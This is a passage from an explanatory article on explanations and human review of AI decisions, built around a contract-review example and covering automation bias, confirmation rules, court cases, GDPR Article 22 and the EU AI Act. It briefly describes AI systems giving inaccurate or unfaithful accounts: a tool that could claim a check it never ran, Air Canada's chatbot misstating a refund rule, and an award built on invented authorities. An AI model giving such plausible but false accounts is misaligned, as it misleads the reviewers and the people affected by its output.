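# Explanations and human review of AI decisions in contract review and other high-stakes uses

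## What do explanation and human review mean when an AI reads a contract?

AI systems are now used in decisions about loans, medical treatment, hiring and university admission, and in legal work such as contract review. Where an error could do serious harm, people commonly ask for two safeguards. One is an explanation, an account given to a person of why the system produced a particular output. The other is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must examine the output, and can change it, before it takes effect. Each term covers several practices, and contract review is a good setting for distinguishing them because most of the evidence a reviewer needs is in one document.

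Contract review means reading an agreement, usually before signature, to find the terms that expose a client to risk. Traditionally, according to *ContractEval* (2025), junior legal staff start by manually extracting the clauses relevant to particular risks. Language models, AI systems that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, now do much of this work. *Claude for the legal industry*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, cites a 2026 survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity in which 87% of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) said their teams use generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Clause identification ranked second among the uses, after summarising.

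A use of AI is high-stakes when its effects on someone's rights, money, health or livelihood are hard to reverse. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) give access to social benefits, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and predictive policing as examples in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. Some contracts meet this definition, though many do not. A routine confidentiality agreement rarely leads to a ruinous loss, but signing the wrong liability clause can commit a business to a loss it cannot renegotiate later.

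### The review, step by step

Anthropic's *review-contract*, a public set of instructions for its models, describes a typical sequence. The user uploads the contract and states which side they are on, when the deal must close and what worries them most. The model then loads the playbook, the company's written list of terms it prefers, accepts or refuses. If there is no playbook, the model can use general commercial standards instead, but it must tell the user.

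Next the model reads the entire contract before it flags anything. The instructions require this because clauses interact. For example, a broad limitation of liability may soften an unlimited promise to cover the other party's losses. The model then compares each clause with the playbook and gives it a colour. Green means the clause is acceptable, yellow means the company should negotiate it, and red means it goes to a senior lawyer or another decision-maker. For each yellow or red clause, the model quotes the current wording, proposes replacement text (a "redline") and adds a short rationale that the user can share with the other side. A lawyer then accepts, rewrites or rejects each proposal.

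Commercial products follow a similar pattern. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, which works inside Word, enters its edits as tracked changes and links its answers to the passages that support them. Users can apply its suggestions one at a time or across the whole document, and this choice strongly affects what "review" means in practice.

The comparison with the playbook is the least visible step. In the simplest design, the model receives the playbook and the contract together and returns a verdict, and nobody can see how it applied the policy. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes an alternative built at Fujitsu for confidentiality agreements. The system turns each playbook entry into a logical rule in advance. For example, one rule treats a clause as a breach of policy if it gives a party more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. When a contract arrives, the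 software splits it into clauses and retrieves the text relevant to each rule. The language model answers true-or-false questions about that text, such as whether the clause covers oral disclosure and whether the deadline is ten days or less, and an ordinary program applies the rule to the answers. A lawyer can therefore trace how the answers led to the finding, but she cannot see why the model gave each answer. If the software fails to retrieve a relevant passage, the model will answer without it.

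### Clause 14.2 and Schedule 3

Suppose a company is about to buy an online service that will hold its customers' personal data. The company's playbook requires the supplier to accept unlimited liability for data breaches. Its AI tool reports "liability for data breaches is uncapped, acceptable" and quotes clause 14.2 word for word in support.

The tool quoted the contract accurately but missed a cap in Schedule 3, an attachment at the back, which limits the supplier's liability for data breaches to £50,000. Under the contract's order of precedence, the schedules override the main clauses, so the tool's conclusion is wrong. If a breach cost the customer £2 million, the customer would have to bear £1.95 million of it.

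Under Anthropic's colour scheme, this finding would be green, so the error would be among the items a busy lawyer has least reason to open. Such errors are a known risk. Microsoft warns that its agent may miss relevant clauses in complex or long documents and can produce fluent, plausible text that is legally incorrect.

### Where the person comes in

A person can enter this process at three points, and the word "oversight" gets used for all of them.

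When a lawyer decides with AI advice, she reads the contract herself, treats the tool's report as one input and forms her own view of the data-breach terms. In Tajouri and colleagues' terms, the tool produces a recommendation, which someone can use or ignore, while the decision is the act that changes something in the world.

Alternatively, the tool does the work and a person approves the result before it takes effect. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, treats this stage as potentially the most consequential because the operator can still intervene before anyone is harmed. But a person can approve a result without reviewing it. A confirmation step is only the required act, such as a click or a signature, by which a person lets an output or action go ahead. For example, a lawyer who presses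 a button to apply forty suggested edits has confirmed all forty, whether or not she read them.

The last possibility is an appeal, where a person hears a complaint after the output has taken effect, such as when a rejected loan applicant asks the bank to look again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the information needed to trigger a review from the information needed to overturn a decision. For the contract, pointing to a £50,000 figure in Schedule 3 would be enough to reopen the tool's finding. Overturning it would also require showing that Schedule 3 prevails over clause 14.2. If the company has already signed, a successful challenge corrects the file, but the cap remains in force.

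In practice, a system meant to advise can easily end up making the decision. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". Whether the law would classify it as automated is a separate question. A person's job title or place on a process chart is therefore weak evidence of the role she really plays, which depends on what she looks at and whether she is free to disagree.

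### Two answers to "why?"

When the lawyer asks why the data-breach terms are acceptable, she could be asking how the tool reached that conclusion or what supports it. Tajouri and colleagues reserve "explanation" for an account of how a decision was made and "justification" for reasons meant to make it acceptable. A justification can be good even if it played no part in how the tool reached its conclusion.

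Philosophers similarly distinguish motivating reasons, for which someone acts, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may also reduce child obesity, which would be a reason in its favour but would not explain why she introduced it.

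The quotation from clause 14.2 is a justification, and Schedule 3 defeats it. A true explanation might be that the software passed the model only the main body of the contract, because the schedules were in a separate file. This would not support the conclusion, but it would help the lawyer far more than the quotation does, because she would know to check the schedules.

The law has long kept these matters apart too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. US courts judge an agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies afterwards. EU law treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. In contract review, this means a tool can give a full account of its work and still be wrong, or be right without giving a usable account.

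Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Most readers would be convinced if the tool's output included the sentence "I checked clause 14.2 against every schedule and found no cap." If no such check took place, that explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination when someone relies on the explanation for a decision with legal consequences. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

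They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Since any explanation simplifies and so loses information, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of asking whether it is faithful. Progress has been partial, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess through indirect tests, whose conclusions can differ across tasks and models.

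### Errors of commission and omission

Some AI errors are easier for a reviewer to catch than others. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, divides the errors of legal AI into two kinds. An error of commission is something false in the output, such as a fabricated citation or a misquoted source, and a reviewer can check it against the record. An error of omission is something missing. Nothing in the output points to the gap, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which audits AI answers about contracts, uses two labels that closely fit this division. An "extra condition" is an obligation or qualifier absent from the source, and a "missing condition" is an exception or condition that the answer leaves out.

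The clause 14.2 report contains both an omission, the missing Schedule 3, and a false statement, the word "uncapped". But a lawyer who checks that statement against the passage the tool cites will find that the passage supports it, so checking the citation won't reveal the error, just as it wouldn't reveal an omission.

Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot, "even in principle", discharge a lawyer's duty where omissions are concerned. That is right about a lawyer who reads only the report. It is a little too pessimistic about contracts, because the source is finite and usually available. A lawyer who reads all of it can find Schedule 3, but she loses the time the tool was supposed to save.

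Williams applies the terms "error of commission" and "error of omission" to the AI's output. In the older research on cockpits and control rooms, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises it, they refer to errors by the person using the aid. That person commits an error of commission by following bad advice and an error of omission by missing a problem that the aid did not flag.

Precision and recall are the standard measures of how well a tool finds clauses. Precision is the share of the passages it returns that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant passages that it returns. In the example, two passages govern liability for data breaches and the tool returned one of them, so its precision is 1/1, or 100%, and its recall is 1/2, or 50%. A tool that returned all 120 clauses of a contract would have perfect recall but a precision of 2/120, under 2%, and the reviewer would still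 have to read the whole contract. Williams doubts that such measures suit AI-drafted documents, because there is no fixed list of everything a good draft might contain. They make sense for finding clauses in a single contract, which is a more bounded task. But they count all relevant passages equally, so a tool with 95% recall can still fail by missing the liability cap.

### Relying on a tool well

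Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in settings such as aviation have found two forms of it: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. A lawyer who has Schedule 3 open on her screen and still accepts "uncapped" shows automation bias. If nobody had sent her the schedules, she would make the same mistake, but it wouldn't be automation bias because she wouldn't have the evidence that the answer was wrong.

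Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies of it in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and stress that it differs from trust, which is an attitude, and from agreement with the machine. Someone who always follows an accurate system will perform well without exercising any judgement. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. For example, a lawyer under-relies on the system if she distrusts an accurate report that a supplier's liability is unlimited and spends a week negotiating for a term that the contract already contains.

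Two rates measure the effect of human review. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Take a hypothetical report with 100 findings, of which 90 are right. A lawyer who approves everything unread has a rate of zero on both measures and ends with 90 correct findings. A more diligent colleague corrects 6 of the 10 errors, a catch rate of 60%, but also makes 9 of the 90 correct findings wrong, a wrong-override rate of 10%, so she ends with 87. Her review made the report less accurate overall, but her client is probably still better off if one of her six corrections was the £50,000 cap.

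## Why are explanations and manual confirmations used to settle disputes?

Accuracy is only one reason to have a person review an AI decision. A rejected job applicant wants reasons she can dispute. A company that has signed a bad contract wants to know who approved it, while the supplier wants proof that the company agreed. An explanation or confirmation that meets one of these needs may not meet another.

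### What each safeguard has to do

To challenge a decision, a person has to know what to dispute. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on draft rules in Colorado, gives the example of a job applicant. If the employer tells her only that it considered "employment information", she has nothing to investigate. If it tells her that its records show four months of relevant experience and it required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or the conclusion it drew. The explanation has to be faithful as well as specific, since an applicant who rebuts a reason that played no part in the decision has wasted her appeal. Human confirmation helps her only if the person who gives it can change the outcome. Thornhill also wants a record, made at the time, of what that person considered.

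A reviewer trying to catch an error before it does harm mostly needs directions to the evidence, such as a list of the files the tool did and did not read. She must confirm the output before it takes effect, and the screen must show her the specific fact that could be wrong.

People can assign responsibility without knowing how a model works. They only need to establish who deployed it, who approved its output and whether those people had the authority to do so. A signature can settle this even if the signatory read nothing, which makes signatures easy to collect and easy to abuse.

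An act can also prove consent, but only if the person was free to refuse and could see the terms. She needs an explanation of what she is buying, for how long and at what price, but she does not need to know why a machine offered that price.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not adequately understand their evidence or arguments. Reasons that address the losing party's best argument may help, as may a chance for parties to confirm, before the decision, that the decision-maker has understood their case. But the losing party may accept a plausible but inaccurate explanation as readily as one that reflects how the decision was made, and so drop a challenge they should have brought.

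### Confirmation in contract law

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds people even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. The Act uses confirmation more narrowly, to decide who bears the loss from a mistake.

Suppose a buyer wants 100 widgets but types 1,000 into a seller's automated website. Section 10 of the Act, which Arizona enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets her avoid the order if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, she must promptly notify the seller when she learns of the mistake and say that she did not intend the order. She must also return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and must not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. If the site had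 displayed "1,000 widgets" and asked her to confirm, she could not use this rule and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The drafters wanted to give sellers a reason to build such confirmation screens.

This remedy is available only to an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's system. Section 10 has a separate rule for parties who have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors in transmission, whether a person or a machine makes them. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it. In all other cases, the law of mistake and the parties' contract apply. A buyer of information may also be unable to undo the purchase, because she can delete a file but cannot give back the benefit of having had access to it.

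EU law requires more of the seller. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, online sellers must give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before they order, and must acknowledge the order without undue delay. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, the seller must show the main features of the purchase, the total price and any minimum duration directly before the consumer orders. The order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, or the consumer is not bound. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a dispute over a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is. The seller must also send a confirmation in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The correction step is meant to catch errors, the button records consent, and the confirmation gives the consumer her own evidence.

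These rules barely cover contracts that an AI system makes on someone's behalf. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 partly to fill that gap, and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, a system's action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they did not agree on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

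Article 8 softens this, but it is optional for countries that adopt the law. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the customer in the clause 14.2 example had let an AI agent accept the supplier's terms, including the £50,000 cap, without a lawyer reading them, the contract would be valid and the acceptance would be the customer's. Article 8 would probably not help the customer, because the cap appears in the contract and the supplier would have little reason to think the customer's system accepted it by accident.

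The guide acknowledges that people may struggle to explain an AI system's actions or trace them to anyone's will. The drafters considered a duty to disclose information about such systems but left that to other laws. They dealt with the difficulty of explanation mainly by settling who bears the risk.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it, so businesses may prefer to write their own terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of such terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

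### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell that kept it liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped creating new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

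Six days later, the order book had become so thin that the exchange's software classified two customers as unable to cover their loans of ether. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software offered ether at 10 bitcoin each when it found too few orders to work from, while the going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

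Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake about the price, which would cancel the trades if B2C2 had known about it. But B2C2's software had no knowledge in the ordinary sense, and nobody at the firm had seen the trades happen. The majority, which had four judges according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), looked instead to the programmer, Maxime Boonen. They asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept its price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They would also have considered anything he learned later, before the trades took place.

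The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his software running and did not think it likely that anyone would pay it. The majority accepted this and also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust.

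The majority could reason this way because the software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. They could trace the price to a choice that Boonen had made, and Boonen could explain that choice in court. Nobody chooses each of a language model's answers, so the test would be much harder to apply to a contract that such a model negotiated. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the question to judges.

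Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's own reaction made this easy to answer, because at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he did not think the parties had agreed to be bound by such an obvious malfunction.

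The majority replied that the parties had chosen not to bargain for a right to review or confirm their trades, and that a court should not add one afterwards. A person could not have confirmed every trade in a market where programs place orders within milliseconds, but the exchange could have held any order priced at, say, ten times the last trade until someone approved it. Quoine's staff would then have seen the problem before any bitcoin moved. If B2C2 had also needed to approve the order, it would have known what was happening, although on the majority's reasoning that knowledge might not have been enough to cancel the trades.

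### Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a customer who did read a chatbot's answer before buying tickets. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

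Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He did not need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, and Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked.

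An ordinary confirmation screen would have changed little, because it would have shown the flights and the price, which were correct. The error concerned a later refund, so the screen would have helped only if it had stated that Air Canada did not give bereavement fares after travel. Moffatt also telephoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule on late applications.

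The decision also gives a small example of how written reasons let readers find mistakes. Rivers set out his calculation of the damages, and it contains two errors that nobody could have noticed from the final amount alone. He added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 to get $474.23 instead of $464.23. He then added the two ticket prices, $794.98 and $845.38, to get $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36. Each error cost Moffatt $10, so on the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been $670.88, not $650.88.

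### When AI drafts the decision

In arbitration, the parties have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts annul the result only on narrow grounds. The loser can rarely appeal because the arbitrator got the law wrong, so it matters a good deal who decides the case.

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued entirely on documents. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that both parties must opt in. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, the AAA trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases. The system first summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs.

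The parties confirm that the system has understood their arguments, and the human arbitrator judges its reasoning. The parties know their own case best, so they can readily notice a missing argument, and they may find it easier to accept a loss after confirming that they were understood. Faegre Drinker cites early tests in which the AAA found that cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Much of that saving would be lost if the arbitrator worked through every file from scratch. It would be more revealing than these figures to know how often the arbitrator changes the outcome in the draft.

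AAA (2026) offered the service only for two-party construction disputes and expected to expand it later that year. At the end of May, KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described it as limited to a narrow set of cases.

Parties who choose this service know that AI will draft the award. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, the losing party alleges that the arbitrator used AI without telling anyone. John LaPaglia had brought a consumer claim against Valve, the company behind the Steam video game store. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set aside the award against him, alleging that the arbitrator had handed his decision-making over to ChatGPT. His petition cites factual claims that he says had no basis in the record, and the short time the arbitrator took to issue the 29-page award. It also cites ChatGPT's output saying that a passage from the award read as if AI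 had written it, which is weak evidence because a chatbot's assessment of style does not establish who wrote a passage.

A Quebec court had firmer evidence in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, where it annulled an award in April 2026 after finding that the sole arbitrator had relied on nonexistent legal authorities. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, which implies that LaPaglia had not won on that ground by then.

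The Quebec court said that an award might stand if AI had played only a minor part, but here the invented sources formed the core of the reasoning, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The losing side also argued that the award misapplied the rules on time limits. The court rejected this argument because an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. The award would probably have stood if the arbitrator had misread real cases without using AI.

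A human arbitrator signed the Quebec award, so a signature alone did not protect the parties. The AAA's service is better in that everyone knows about the AI and agrees to it in advance. Whether its human check is more thorough depends on what the arbitrator does before signing.

### Who takes the blame?

A human signature can also do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed.

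The same thing could happen in contract review. A junior lawyer might have twenty minutes to approve forty findings from a tool that never received the schedules. She approves them, the client signs, and nobody notices the £50,000 cap in the schedules until after a breach. Her name is recorded beside "uncapped, acceptable", but the record probably doesn't include who set the deadline or who configured the tool to read only the main body of the contract.

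*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. If he is right, requiring oversight does harm, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so keep a system it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, with both subject to public review before the algorithm is adopted.

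Defenders of named reviewers can reply that responsibility changes behaviour. A lawyer who must answer for an approval has a reason to ask for the schedules, insist on more time or refuse to sign. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

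But accountability can only improve what the reviewer can change. If the junior lawyer cannot get the schedules or delay the signing, holding her responsible will make her more anxious without making the contract safer, and she may start overriding correct findings to protect herself. The Quebec arbitrator had full control and sole responsibility, yet he still relied on authorities that did not exist. His reputation presumably suffered, but the parties had to start again with a new arbitrator.

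The incentive argument is stronger when it applies to whoever can change the system. Section 10 puts the cost of a missing confirmation screen on the seller, who can build one. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without looking for an employee to blame. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposes extending this principle to the companies that develop AI. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. A firm that adopts a contract-review tool may be in that position, and it can in turn pass the liability on to the lawyer who clicks to confirm the tool's output.

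## What does the law require of automated and AI-assisted decisions?

Most laws on automated decisions protect individuals, and several apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The affected person's rights can therefore depend on whether someone reviewed the output, even if nobody disputes the output itself. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer at the lowest possible cost. Newer rules, including the EU's AI Act, apply even when a person makes the final decision.

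### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

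The leading judgment is *C-634/21* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

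The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the automated decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

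Under the ruling, credit scoring of this kind can be lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provides such an exception, and noted that the German court had serious doubts about this.

This test depends on what lenders do with a score, so a bank cannot avoid it just by having a loan officer make the final decision. Suppose a bank's staff open 1,000 files with low scores and refuse 980 of them. The staff could have approved any of the applicants, but the score largely determined who got a loan. An accurate score and officers who checked every file carefully could also produce these numbers, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review was a formality. The CJEU set no percentage, and it did not examine what the loan officers did, because the German court had already found how much weight the score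 carried.

### What must an explanation contain?

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the main ruling on what this means. The case arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. Yet the information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

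A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to CK. The expert proposed disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

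The CJEU held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can see which data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the firm must meet it however complex the system is. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

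The explanation must be faithful, because it has to describe what the firm actually did. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the result it reported to her did not match the profiling that led to the refusal. The case did not raise the technical question of whether anyone can extract a faithful account from a language model.

Dun & Bradstreet also could not refuse an explanation just by invoking trade secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling bars national laws, such as Austria's, that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. CK can check her own data for mistakes, but she may have to rely on the authority or court to check anything withheld from her.

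These rights may soon change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing wording remains the law until they finish.

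### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. When Uber's software flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. It also deactivated accounts for low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. A deactivated driver could no longer earn money through Uber.

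The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch data protection authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It examined events between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had since stopped the violations. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority, CNIL, attributes the main finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions.

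Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that the company now uses human reviews and lets drivers appeal. TaxiPoint puts Uber's 2025 global turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is roughly 1.9% of that turnover. The GDPR allows up to 4% for such breaches.

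The fine shows that an organisation can be penalised for having no reviewer, but not how much review would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question more directly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had examined the drivers' cases. The court still treated the decisions as automated because Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on its reviewers may therefore have to prove what they did.

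### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI according to its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and assessing people for loans, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. For most remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two people must separately verify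 a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it uses the system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, it must tell those people that it is doing so. A bank that bought software with an excellent override function but allowed its staff only thirty seconds per file would probably breach Article 26, even if the provider had done everything Article 14 requires.

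Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system in most of the Annex III categories and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, this right covers decisions made by a human with AI advice. But it gives her less insight into the software, since the deployer must explain the system's role but need not describe its logic. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

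The EU has delayed most of these requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the Act will apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

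Article 86 is in another chapter, and the new regulation did not amend it. The Act's general start date also remained 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A rejected loan applicant could therefore claim an explanation under Article 86 today. The bank could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and that the Act exempts older systems until someone redesigns them. That reply seems strong enough to give the right little practical effect for now.

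### Consumer credit and the UK

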